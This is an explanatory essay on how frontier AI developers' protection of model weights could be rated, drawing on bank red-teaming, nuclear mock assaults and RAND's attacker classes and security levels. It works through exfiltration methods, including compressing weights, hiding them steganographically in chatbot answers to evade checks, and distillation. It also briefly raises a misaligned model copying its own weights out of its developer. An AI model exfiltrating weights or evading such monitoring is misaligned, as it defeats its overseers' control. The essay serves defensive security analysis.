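A threat intelligence company first studies the bank and its likely attackers and writes scenarios, such as a criminal group trying to reach the payment system. A red team then carries them out against live systems. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the exercise, so the testers can see whether the ordinary defenders notice. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank agrees a repair plan with its supervisor.

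Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that regulators select to undergo such a test at least every three years. The detailed rules require the active attack to last at least 12 weeks. At one test every three years, a bank would need about 175 years to collect 59 tests, even if every result were clean and nothing else changed.

Neither scheme awards a pass or a fail. Under the EU law, the authority issues an attestation, but this confirms only that the firm carried out the test according to the rules, not how well the firm resisted. The attestation allows authorities in other countries to accept the test.

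Giving a bank a list of repairs instead of a pass or fail makes sense, because a bank that could fail would have reason to choose a narrow target, hire a gentle red team and hint to its defenders that a test was coming. With only repairs at stake, it has less to lose from a good attack. The supervisor also avoids certifying a bank as safe based on one clean test, which would prove very little.

The rules help organisations learn more from the tests but make the tests a worse measure of effort. If the red team gets stuck, the control group can give it a *leg-up*, such as a password or access to an internal computer, so that it can test the defences further in. A report may then describe an attack that reached the payment system in ten weeks, even though the team might never have got past the outer network without help. But without the leg-up, the bank might have learned nothing about the inner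 network. To get both kinds of information, a developer would have to record the effort for each stage separately and mark where the team received help.

The red team also can't use every method a criminal can. TIBER-EU forbids it to bribe, threaten or blackmail employees, or to deliberately endanger critical services. These limits are reasonable, but they rule out some of the easiest attacks.

Because individual results are confidential, customers can't use them to compare banks. The Bank of England does publish common findings, which are mostly familiar weaknesses such as poor access control, badly configured or unpatched systems, slow detection, and staff who give information to attackers. The schemes evidently find things worth fixing, but the public findings don't show whether a successful attack takes more effort than it did in 2014.

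### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does judge whether a plant's defenders succeeded. It begins with a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, and who may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and help from an insider. The number of attackers and the details of their equipment are secret. The law exempts plants from defending against enemy states.

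In a *force-on-force exercise*, a mock attack team tries to get past the plant's guards. Both sides use laser equipment instead of bullets, and referees decide who has been hit and which barriers have fallen. The attackers win if they reach and "destroy" a complete *target set*, a group of machines whose combined loss could damage the reactor core. If they win, the plant has to correct the weakness or put temporary protection in place.

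This is closer to a vault rating than anything the banks do, because it specifies the attackers, their tools and the result that counts as failure. It also tests detection, delay and response together, so a plant with thick walls can still fail if its guards are slow.

In the exercises of the 1990s, the NRC found significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants, even though the conditions favoured the defenders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in 2003 and found that the NRC had tested each plant only about once every eight years. Plants knew the date well in advance, and some put more guards on duty than usual. The mock attackers lacked training in terrorist tactics, and some carried rubber guns.

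The NRC rebuilt the programme after the attacks of September 2001, with better-trained attackers and more realistic equipment. A 2005 law requires an exercise at each plant at least every three years. Mock attackers have won much less often since the rebuild. Plants added guards and barriers after 2001, which probably explains part of the drop, but the attackers, rules and threat also changed, so the success rates before and after aren't comparable.

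The plants still get advance notice of an exercise, partly for safety, because armed guards have to know that the people climbing the fence are mock attackers. A second shift protects the plant in the meantime. An exercise therefore shows how guards perform when they expect an attack.

Critics also objected to the choice of attackers. In 2004 the industry hired Wackenhut to supply them, but Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants, so its employees could be testing their own colleagues. The 2005 law required the NRC to reduce such conflicts of interest.

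The NRC oversees more than fifty sites, so it can collect results from 59 exercises within a few years. It can use the combined results to estimate the industry's average, though a good result at one plant doesn't make another plant safer. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a regulator of weight security would have too few tests of each company and couldn't make up the shortfall by pooling results across companies.

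*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, and outlines a possible regulator that would use independent government penetration tests on high-risk AI developers. The regulator would also use audits, inspections and incident reports, so passing a penetration test would be only part of the evidence of a developer's security.

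Any such regulator would also have to choose which attacker to test against. A 2006 GAO review of the nuclear design basis threat found that the NRC had removed some weapons from its staff's draft after the industry objected. The GAO said this made it appear that the NRC had considered what plants could feasibly defend against, rather than only what terrorists might do. A plant could pass every exercise if the simulated attackers were limited to what its guards can handle.

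## How do today's scales for weight security define attackers?

AI developers can use a more open description of attackers than the NRC's, which keeps the number of attackers secret. In 2024 RAND sorted attempts to steal model weights into five *operational capacities*, numbered OC1 to OC5, and described the security a developer would need against each. The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that made the news in December 2026 used this scale.

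### Five classes of attacker

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | an amateur's attempt | one person with broad security skills | several days | up to $1,000 | no infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | a professional looking for easy targets | one person with broad security skills | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal hacking infrastructure |
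| OC3 | a crime syndicate or an insider | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | a leading state agency's standard operation | 100 people, including hackers, spies and specialists in physical operations | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
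| OC5 | a top state's highest priority | 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | several years | up to $1 billion | infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND defines each class by its resources and treats the names as examples. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a capable criminal group belongs in OC2 when it sends the same attack to thousands of companies and in OC3 when it spends months attacking one of them.

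RAND's definition of attackers is much closer to a vault standard than "sophisticated hackers" would be. Like UL, RAND specifies the team's size and working time. It sets a budget where UL lists tools, and it roughly describes the attackers' skill, which UL leaves to its choice of testers.

The budgets look small for the number of people. OC4 allows $10 million for 100 person-years of work, or $100,000 per person per year, which would have to cover tools as well as pay. The figures make more sense if the state already owns most of what it needs and pays only the added cost of the operation.

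RAND combined money, skill, staff, infrastructure and prior access into a single scale, on which each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. Real attackers can be stronger in some of these areas than in others. Roche, who broke the Infineon chip, used about €40,000 of equipment, which is over the budget for OC2 but well within that for OC3. He worked alone, like an OC1 attacker, but his project took two years, including long pauses, which is longer than OC4 allows. RAND advises readers to choose the class that fits best and adjust their defences where an attacker differs from it.

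### Five levels of security

A developer's *security level*, from SL1 to SL5, depends on which class of attacker its defences should stop. The wording changes along the way:

| Level | What the system does | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" | amateur attempts (OC1) |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most" | professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | crime syndicates or insiders (OC3) |
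| SL4 | "can likely thwart most" | standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions (OC4) |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) |

RAND's definition of SL4 requires a system to be hard for a state to break into, but its definition of SL5 requires only a reasonable case that the system would be hard to break into. RAND also describes an SL5 system more briefly as one protected from state break-ins, and a reader who sees only that version will expect more than the full definition requires.

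The caution is understandable, because a firmer promise would have had very little evidence behind it. RAND's experts agreed much less about the capabilities of OC4 and OC5 attackers than about those of the lower classes, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

"Likely" has no number attached either. Suppose it means that an SL4 system stops nine out of ten OC4 operations. RAND says that the leading states can carry out operations of this kind more than 100 times a year. If five of them target the same developer in one year, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

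1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41%.

An SL4 rating, like a safe's rating, describes a single attack. A developer could therefore deserve the rating and still have a substantial chance of having its weights stolen within the year. This matters less for safes, because several burglars seldom target the same one.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND then listed the routes by which these attackers might reach the weights. It found 38, in nine groups:

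| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | exploiting software that the developer has not updated |
| Using other people's credentials | 4 | tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | using a backdoor that someone deliberately built into a product |
| Going around the main security system | 3 | finding a less secure copy of the data |
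| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | writing a prompt that makes the system run the attacker's code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | planting a device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | tampering with equipment or services the developer buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

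RAND looked for a real case of each attack route working against a digital system. Where it found none, it kept the route if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several reported cases that were not public. Some routes are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

The list is useful because it stops a developer from assuming that strong protection against one kind of attack covers the others. Excellent protection against hacking doesn't prevent bribery, just as the vault door at Hatton Garden didn't prevent burglars from drilling through the wall.

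RAND's list of 38 attack routes is also incomplete, and RAND assumes that capable states know of routes that its experts do not. None of the 38 involves a model copying its own weights out of the company, a route that has since received more attention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes model weight security among its "blocking interventions" in the part on misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. RAND's classes of attacker do not cover such a system, which would already be inside the company and might work very fast, but would have no budget in the ordinary sense.

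### Scoring the routes from 1 to 5

RAND estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score represents the rough likelihood that one operation by that class would succeed using that route. An operation can succeed only if the weakness exists, the attackers can exploit it, and they are willing to accept the cost and risk.

Exploiting a flaw counts as success if it brings the attackers meaningfully closer to the weights, even if they still need several other attacks to copy them. Using the same flaw to take over an office computer with no useful permissions would not be enough.

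RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. They gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's draft scores, and then discussed them in workshops.

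The scores are less precise than they look in a table. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND didn't calculate averages and describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion. When an expert called a route infeasible for a class of attackers that had already used it, RAND disregarded that judgment.

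The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Their views varied widely on physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and human spies, which academics study less and fewer attackers use. They disagreed particularly about *side-channel attacks*, in which an attacker learns secrets from physical signals, as Roche did, and about whether some attackers have a large stock of *zero-days*, software flaws that the vendor and the security community do not yet know about.

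They also agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were, and that insiders were a significant risk. Their estimates were closest together for OC1 to OC3 and furthest apart for OC4 and OC5. The scores for states are therefore the least reliable, although the top two levels depend on them.

EN 1143-1 and the Common Criteria also rely on numbers that committees chose, but their testers then attack the product. A committee may overvalue an industrial drill, but the eight minutes that a safe door lasted are still a measurement. RAND's scores are not based on such measurements, although evidence from past attacks helps keep them realistic.

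### From scores to a list of measures

RAND used the scores to assign security measures to levels. If a route scores above 1 for a class of attacker, the developer needs protection against that route at the matching security level.

If a route scores 1 for the first three classes, 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, the measures against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes follow this general pattern, because RAND considered them likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4, OC5 or both. Experts then adjusted the lists to account for how measures work together and for the need for more than one layer of defence.

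The threshold is cautious, since even a score of 2 is enough to require protection. But the scores describe attacks on an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. The only exception is for routes meant specifically to defeat a particular defence, where the experts assumed the target had that defence. RAND therefore estimated how well attackers would do before the developer added most of its protection. It did not score the same attackers against a company with every SL3 or SL4 measure in place, which is what a buyer of a rating would most like to know.

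Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The first four show how the demands grow:

| Level | Some measures it adds | Testing it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | multifactor login, access logs, encryption of the weights where possible | internal reviews |
| SL2 | weights stored only on servers, central management of encryption keys, monitoring of copies | external reviews, rewards for reporting flaws, drills for staff |
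| SL3 | central storage on dedicated devices, interfaces that make copying harder, approval by several people, two independent layers of security | continuous penetration tests, tests of the buildings, an elite external red team |
| SL4 | isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, a ban on devices nearby | stricter versions of the earlier tests |

The SL2 measures are mostly good practice that a careful company would follow anyway. At SL3, the developer has to assume that an attacker has some unexpected advantage, such as a zero-day, an employee's access or better knowledge of the system than its builders have. The main response is to reduce the ways an attacker could get to the weights. Fewer people have access, and they must use simple software that doesn't let them copy the weights freely.

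The measures also have to cover every place the weights are used. RAND considered five: training, research on the trained model, use inside the company, access for customers over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. A laboratory testing a bank card deals with far less variety. A company also can't simply seal a model in a room if customers expect it to be available all day.

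### Red-teaming as an item on the list

For SL3, RAND wants an elite external red team with substantial funding and access to the developer's designs and code. The team should test what an insider could do and pay particular attention to the weights and the login systems. Vault testers similarly receive the drawings before they start. Access to designs and code saves a red team from spending most of its time finding out what a patient attacker would eventually learn.

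But RAND's overview of SL3 lists the red-team exercise as one of several dozen required measures and doesn't set a result, such as a number of weeks the defences must hold. If two developers hired excellent red teams, and one team copied the weights in four days while the other failed to in three months, both developers would have carried out the measure. If the first developer then claimed SL3, the definition of the level would count against it, but the list of measures alone would not.

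Vault ratings and RAND's security levels both define the attacker in advance, but they differ mainly in whether the defense is then tested against that attacker. UL bases a TL-30 label on an attempt to break into a sample safe in a laboratory. RAND has experts choose the measures that ought to stop the attacker, so an SL4 rating is a forecast of what would happen if 100 people spent a year trying to steal the weights.

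In the terms used for safes, each security level is defined by an effort rating, but developers reach it by completing a checklist. Checklists can go out of date without anyone noticing. SL4 calls for confidential computing where it is available, and researchers cheaply defeated the leading versions of it in 2025. A developer using it could tick the same box before and after those attacks, although it had become weaker protection against anyone with physical access to the machines. A new test attack would have revealed the change. SL4 also requires guards and bans devices near the weights, so the failure of one measure need not expose them.

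RAND calls its lists of requirements "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says that security teams should use them to inform their own decisions. It says that judging which real systems meet the requirements is difficult and even controversial, and it expects the lists to need corrections.

There are good reasons for working this way. Staging a full OC4 attack would require 100 people for a year, and one failed attack would prove very little. A list also helps a developer decide what to do next, whereas a report that a red team got in after 24 person-weeks leaves the developer to work out which improvements would make the next attack take 100 person-weeks.

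RAND also chose fixed levels because a common scale at least makes clear what each company is trying to stop. General frameworks for computer security, including the one from the American standards agency NIST, have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND thinks this is reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money. But when a theft could harm everyone else, it becomes a public problem if companies have very different ideas of "robust" security. A fixed list does carry a risk, since a company may focus on completing it and neglect weaknesses of its own that the list doesn't cover.

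### Using the same attackers for other secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reuses the five attacker classes but considers how to protect the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models instead of the model weights. It identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and defines five *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5.

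Stealing the techniques used to train a model can be as serious as stealing its weights, because a rival who learns the techniques may be able to train a similar model without them. According to the study, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

The same attackers can steal ideas much more easily than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers know the ideas and discuss them in documents, in meetings and at conferences. The experts in the study rated risks from people and careless procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including OC1.

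A company might therefore have SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider reasonable if the company thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. They add that stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so protecting insights also requires suitable protection for the weights. A single grade for "security at Company X" would hide the difference between the two levels, just as a single time for a GSA cabinet would hide the difference between forced and surreptitious entry.

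The later study is also more explicit about its purpose, which is to describe what a company would probably need in order to protect a given insight from a given class of attacker, without saying whether the company should do so. The measures at ISL4 and ISL5 include shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and a company might need a government's help to carry out some of them.

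### Standards and company promises

Work on formal standards has followed. The SL5 Task Force has a standard for the top level, RAND has one for SL3, and NIST has a draft numbered SP 800-239. A standard can settle much of what RAND's lists left open, such as what counts as "isolated" storage. To work like UL 687, it would also have to require a test attack and specify who carries it out and what counts as failure.

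In 2024 RAND noted that developers' safety frameworks often defined their levels by who should be unable to steal the model, but did not yet have concrete plans for the security measures. RAND designed its levels partly to fill that gap.

A promise of this kind depends on which attackers the company excludes. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. Anthropic said that neither its own security nor any other frontier developer's was good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it was investing heavily to improve.

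This is more informative than a list of encryption and access controls, because an outsider learns which attackers the company does not expect to stop. But it doesn't match RAND's scale exactly. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates together in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same. A company that can stop the syndicates but not its most capable insiders falls somewhere between SL2 and SL3, where the scale has no level.

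### The reviews of December 2026

The reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 became public on 4 December 2026 in the *Financial Times*. According to Faisal, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what a developer needs against a state like China (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

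Anthropic attributed the reviews to RAND in its objection, which is the only public information about who made them. The press accounts don't describe the method or mention a test attack. If Anthropic is right that the reviewers could not see its internal systems, they must have relied on documents, interviews or other outside evidence. Such evidence can show whether a company has a programme against insider threats, but it can hardly show whether the interface to the weights would withstand a determined engineer.

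The objection is therefore fair, but it doesn't help Anthropic much. Outside reviewers could have rated the company too high as easily as too low, and Anthropic concedes in its risk report that it could not stop the most capable attackers. The reviewers and the company seem to agree that neither developer could count on keeping out a state, so their disagreement matters more for the exact grade than for that conclusion.

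"Just below level 3" is hard to interpret. A safe that lasts 28 minutes in a 30-minute test has failed by two minutes, but a developer might be just below SL3 because it has not yet put decoy files on its network, one of the measures on the list, or because hundreds of employees can still copy the weights. Only the second weakness would matter to a crime syndicate.

The news coverage also made the levels sound more certain than RAND had. In Faisal's account, a company at level 3 "can keep out cybercrime syndicates", whereas RAND wrote only that it likely can. Qualifiers like this are easily lost when a grade is reported to the public. UL partly avoids the problem because its grade is a number of minutes, though buyers can misread that too.

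Moving up the scale would require companies to change how they work. According to Mehta, Rosen said that for better security they would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, and that these steps could slow their work on new models. She also wanted the US government to share its expertise and classified assessments of the threat. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, went further, saying that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

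## What does penetration time mean against a remote attacker?

RAND assigns each class of attacker a length of time, from several days for an amateur to several years for a top state. A TL-30 label also gives a time, but its 30 minutes are for two people working on a door. Someone who breaks into an AI company over the internet may do most of the work before touching any of the company's machines. Anyone rating weight security by time therefore has to decide which parts of the attacker's work to count.

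### What changes over a network

Vault testers have about 20 minutes to plan, and UL's clock runs only while they use their tools. A remote attacker can plan for as long as they like. AI developers use much of the same software as everyone else, so the attacker can install a copy at home, search it for flaws for six months, and practise until the attack works every time, all without anyone at the AI company seeing it. If the real attack then takes three minutes, a label based on net working time would leave out nearly all the effort.

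A remote attacker also risks less by failing. A burglar who fails to open a safe leaves drill marks and may be arrested while leaving, whereas an attacker whose deceptive email gets no reply can send a different one next week. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%.

A drill works on one safe at a time, but a software flaw can let an attacker into thousands of networks. The WannaCry attack infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. RAND points out that flaws in widely used software are harder to find than flaws in one company's systems, but the attacker has to find them only once. If a flaw costs $500,000 to find and works against 50 companies, the attacker spends $10,000 per company, while a red team working for one of them would have to spend the full $500,000 to find it. Attackers have a reason to use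 such a flaw sparingly, because each use may expose it, and they lose it everywhere once the vendor fixes it.

Burglars can't pause for long, because they have to finish before the staff return. A remote attacker can take over a computer, do nothing for four months, and continue when the security team is on holiday. Attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic, for months before its disclosure in 2014.

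The theft also leaves the original weights in place, so the owner won't discover it by finding them missing. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a partial remedy, a hidden pattern in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. The pattern survived further training, but they didn't test it against a thief trying to remove it. It could help an owner trace a stolen copy, but it wouldn't prevent the theft.

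The defender has one advantage over a vault's owner, because a program can cut a network connection within seconds, while guards have to travel to the vault. The response time *r* in the inequality *a* + *r* < *D* can then be close to zero. But cutting the connection may also cut off paying customers, so after several false alarms a developer may prefer to have someone investigate first, which increases *r*.

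### Three possible clocks

A rating could measure the effort needed to find a way in, the time an intruder spends inside before anyone notices, or the time needed to move the weights out.

Most people would expect a rating to measure the effort to find a way in, which is also what a red team tries to estimate. That effort can be very small even at a company with good defences. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, where the breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

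How long an intruder stays undetected depends on the defender's alarms as well as the attacker's care. It is also hard to measure, because averages include only detected intruders. A developer that detects intruders after ten days on average may have others who have been inside for a year without being noticed. A red team can add evidence, but only about intruders as stealthy as itself. RAND suggests *honeypots*, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, but many experts believe honeypots are ineffective.

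Penetration time applies best to the step of moving the weights out. An intruder who has reached the weights still has to send a very large file through the developer's network. An *egress limit*, a cap on how fast data can leave, slows this down much as thick steel slows a drill. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used. As with a vault, delay helps the guards only after the first alarm, and this delay comes at the end of the attack, when the intruder has already had many chances to set one off.

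### Moving two terabytes

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. Transferring them takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit per second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

Attackers can shorten this by compressing the weights or by using several connections. In general,

*T* = *S* / (*k* × *n* × *b*)

where *T* is the time in seconds, *S* is the size of the weights in bits, *k* is how many times smaller compression makes them, *n* is the number of connections, and *b* is the speed of each connection in bits per second.

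| Method | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, one connection | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 16 times smaller, one connection | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 16 times smaller, ten connections | 1.7 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100 times smaller, ten connections | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours |

In the last row, compression and extra connections cancel the whole benefit of the slower speed. A developer that checked for unusual traffic every two weeks would have about a dozen chances to notice the 185-day theft, but might miss the 12-day theft.

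Extra connections help the attacker only if the developer caps each one separately. A cap on the total removes that advantage within one data centre, but the same weights may be stored in several. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an attacker controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each, so the theft could be over before any human had time to react.

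The compression figures come from Brown and colleagues. Companies already compress models somewhat, but they need the compressed version to run quickly. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest match from a short list, stored a few rounds of corrections, and then retrained the model.

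Cutting each weight of a small, 1.5-billion-weight model from 16 bits to 1.15 lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The reported compression is 16-fold, but these figures put it closer to 14-fold. The retraining used about a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the original training data.

A model of 7 billion weights did much worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight. It had only a twentieth as much retraining, so a thief who retrained it for longer might recover more of the lost ability. The evidence for the 100-fold figure is weaker still. It comes from a 70-billion-weight model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but Brown and colleagues didn't fully test how well the compressed model worked. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, so a developer setting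 an egress limit has to guess *k*.

In 2024, RAND advised developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, partly because models work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight. A thief may not need the whole file. Many large models consist of sections that specialise in different inputs, and RAND warned that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A test of weight security should therefore count the loss of a fairly small fraction of the file as theft.

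Developers could also try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues did this with extra training, but it made compression only 3% to 10% more costly. They also examined regularly scrambling the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen in different weeks don't fit together. This might work well against a slow theft, but they showed that an attacker can undo much of the scrambling mathematically.

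### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

A chatbot has to send answers to its users, so its developer can't block all outgoing data. An intruder who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in those answers, for instance by choosing between two equally natural words to send a 0 or a 1. Hiding data this way is called *steganography*. Accomplices with ordinary accounts collect the answers and put the pieces together.

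Brown and colleagues estimated how long this would take for a model similar to GPT-4, which they assumed to be 3.6 terabytes. They supposed that the attacker could use up to 200,000 accounts a day and hide data in up to a tenth of each answer. These upper values give the following times:

| What each account receives per day | Full size | 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
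| text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

The type of output matters even more than compression. One image contains about 50 times as much data as ten pages of text, so a thief can hide far more stolen data in the output of a model that generates images.

They also assumed that the developer has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the attack each day. The attacker then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>, where *T* is the number of days the attack takes. With *p* at 0.1%, the figure they chose, compression raises the chance of stealing the model through text alone from about 0.25% to 83%. With *p* at 5%, the theft succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts even with compression.

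The result therefore depends heavily on the daily chance of detection, which nobody has measured. A chance of 0.1% a day seems low for an operation that uses 200,000 accounts daily, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored how heavier activity might attract attention. RAND's list for SL3 includes monitoring across all users, which might reveal so many false accounts. The table is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting a real theft.

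A developer can reduce how much data an intruder can hide in each answer. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a computer generates the randomness from a starting number called a *seed*. A separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation with the same prompt and seed to check whether the model would have chosen those tokens, a method described in Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 paper. An intruder who swaps words to hide data causes mismatches. Small numerical differences between machines also cause mismatches, so an intruder can still hide a little data among them.

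The check left room to hide data in less than 0.5% of the traffic from a model of 30 billion weights. Stealing a 1-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte of data a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut that to less than two weeks. The check works only if the intruder hasn't also taken over the server that runs it.

The same paper suggests that a theft lasting months or years may not be worthwhile, because the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that the best freely downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. By that measure, a thief who spent 185 days stealing a frontier model might end up with something no better than a free download. But this doesn't hold for a model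 with an unusual ability that open models still lack, or for an unreleased model that was far ahead of its rivals when the theft began.

### Egress limits in practice

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures for its model Claude Opus 4. The controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and Anthropic can block unusual traffic that might be a theft. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. Anthropic also found that introducing the limits forced it to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

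The reasoning is the same as for a vault, but Anthropic didn't announce the limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. The measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

RAND gives example limits. For SL3, it suggests that approved researchers could run any code they like on the weights but each receive no more than 1 gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 such accounts. An attacker with one account would need 2,000 months to copy a two-terabyte model. Someone who took over all 50 would need 40 months, or 2.5 months with 16-fold compression. For SL4, RAND wants a cap on the total output across all connections, perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. It wants hardware to enforce the cap, such as a cable that can't carry data any faster, because an intruder who controls the software can switch off a limit set in software.

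RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly affect legitimate use. Others thought they wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

By a rough estimate, both groups could be right about different systems. For a two-terabyte model, 5% a year is 100 gigabytes, or about 25,000 bits per second, which is enough to send ten pages of plain text a day to about 9,000 people. That could be enough for a research model used only by a company's own staff. But a chatbot with 100 million users, at the same ten pages each, would send out about 3 terabytes of text a day. That is more than the entire model, so no limit on its total output could prevent a theft by itself.

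Two papers by Rinberg and others, each with a co-author at Anthropic, propose ways to narrow this gap. The first is the checking method described above. The second, from 2026, relies on text being much easier to compress than weights. If the sender and receiver both have the same small language model, they can compress answers to about 10% of their size without losing a word. If the large model first rewrites its answer more concisely, that falls to about 3%. At 3%, the SL4 cap would be enough for roughly 300,000 users instead of 9,000, without increasing the amount of data a thief could take.

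The same paper proposes an even tighter limit, in which the most capable model sends out only "yes" or "no". A smaller model outside the protected area drafts an answer, sends the large model ten questions about it, and revises the draft using the replies. With these ten bits, the small model solved 23% to 72% of the easier problems that it had failed and the large model had solved, but only 7% to 38% of the harder ones.

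However, the small model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. On one set of school maths problems, it recovered 19% on its own and 23% with the larger model's help, which means much of the benefit came from checking its own work. The larger model also had access to the correct answers, which it wouldn't have with a real customer. The method is far from replacing an ordinary chatbot, but it might suit a model that is too dangerous to connect in any other way.

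These limits cover only the exits where the developer has installed them. They don't apply to a disk that someone carries out of the building, or to a forgotten copy of the weights on an ordinary server. A rating based on egress time would have to list the copies and exits it covers.

### Copying the ability without the weights

*Distillation* means training one model on another model's answers. A company sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model to give similar answers, without accessing the rival's weights. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, warned that AI companies based in China were using distillation against American frontier models, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

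An egress limit meant to protect weights does very little against an attacker who collects the model's answers. At about 17 bits per token, a billion tokens of answers take up roughly 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte model. The developer also sells these answers, so it can't simply block them. Rinberg and colleagues warn that their compression methods could help someone who can query a model extract more of its knowledge per bit.

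Distillation is still not as good as theft. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform much worse than the originals, and the copier has to pay for the answers and for training. Some attacks fall between distillation and theft, such as 2024 work cited by Brown and colleagues in which researchers calculated a model's exact final layer just by querying it.

RAND's measures for SL3 include watching for customers whose questions look like attempts at distillation and limiting how much any one account can ask. A rating would need to treat distillation as a separate attack with its own result, as GSA does for forced and surreptitious entry. Otherwise a developer could earn a high grade for protecting its weights while a rival copied much of the model's capabilities by querying it.

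### How long a rating lasts

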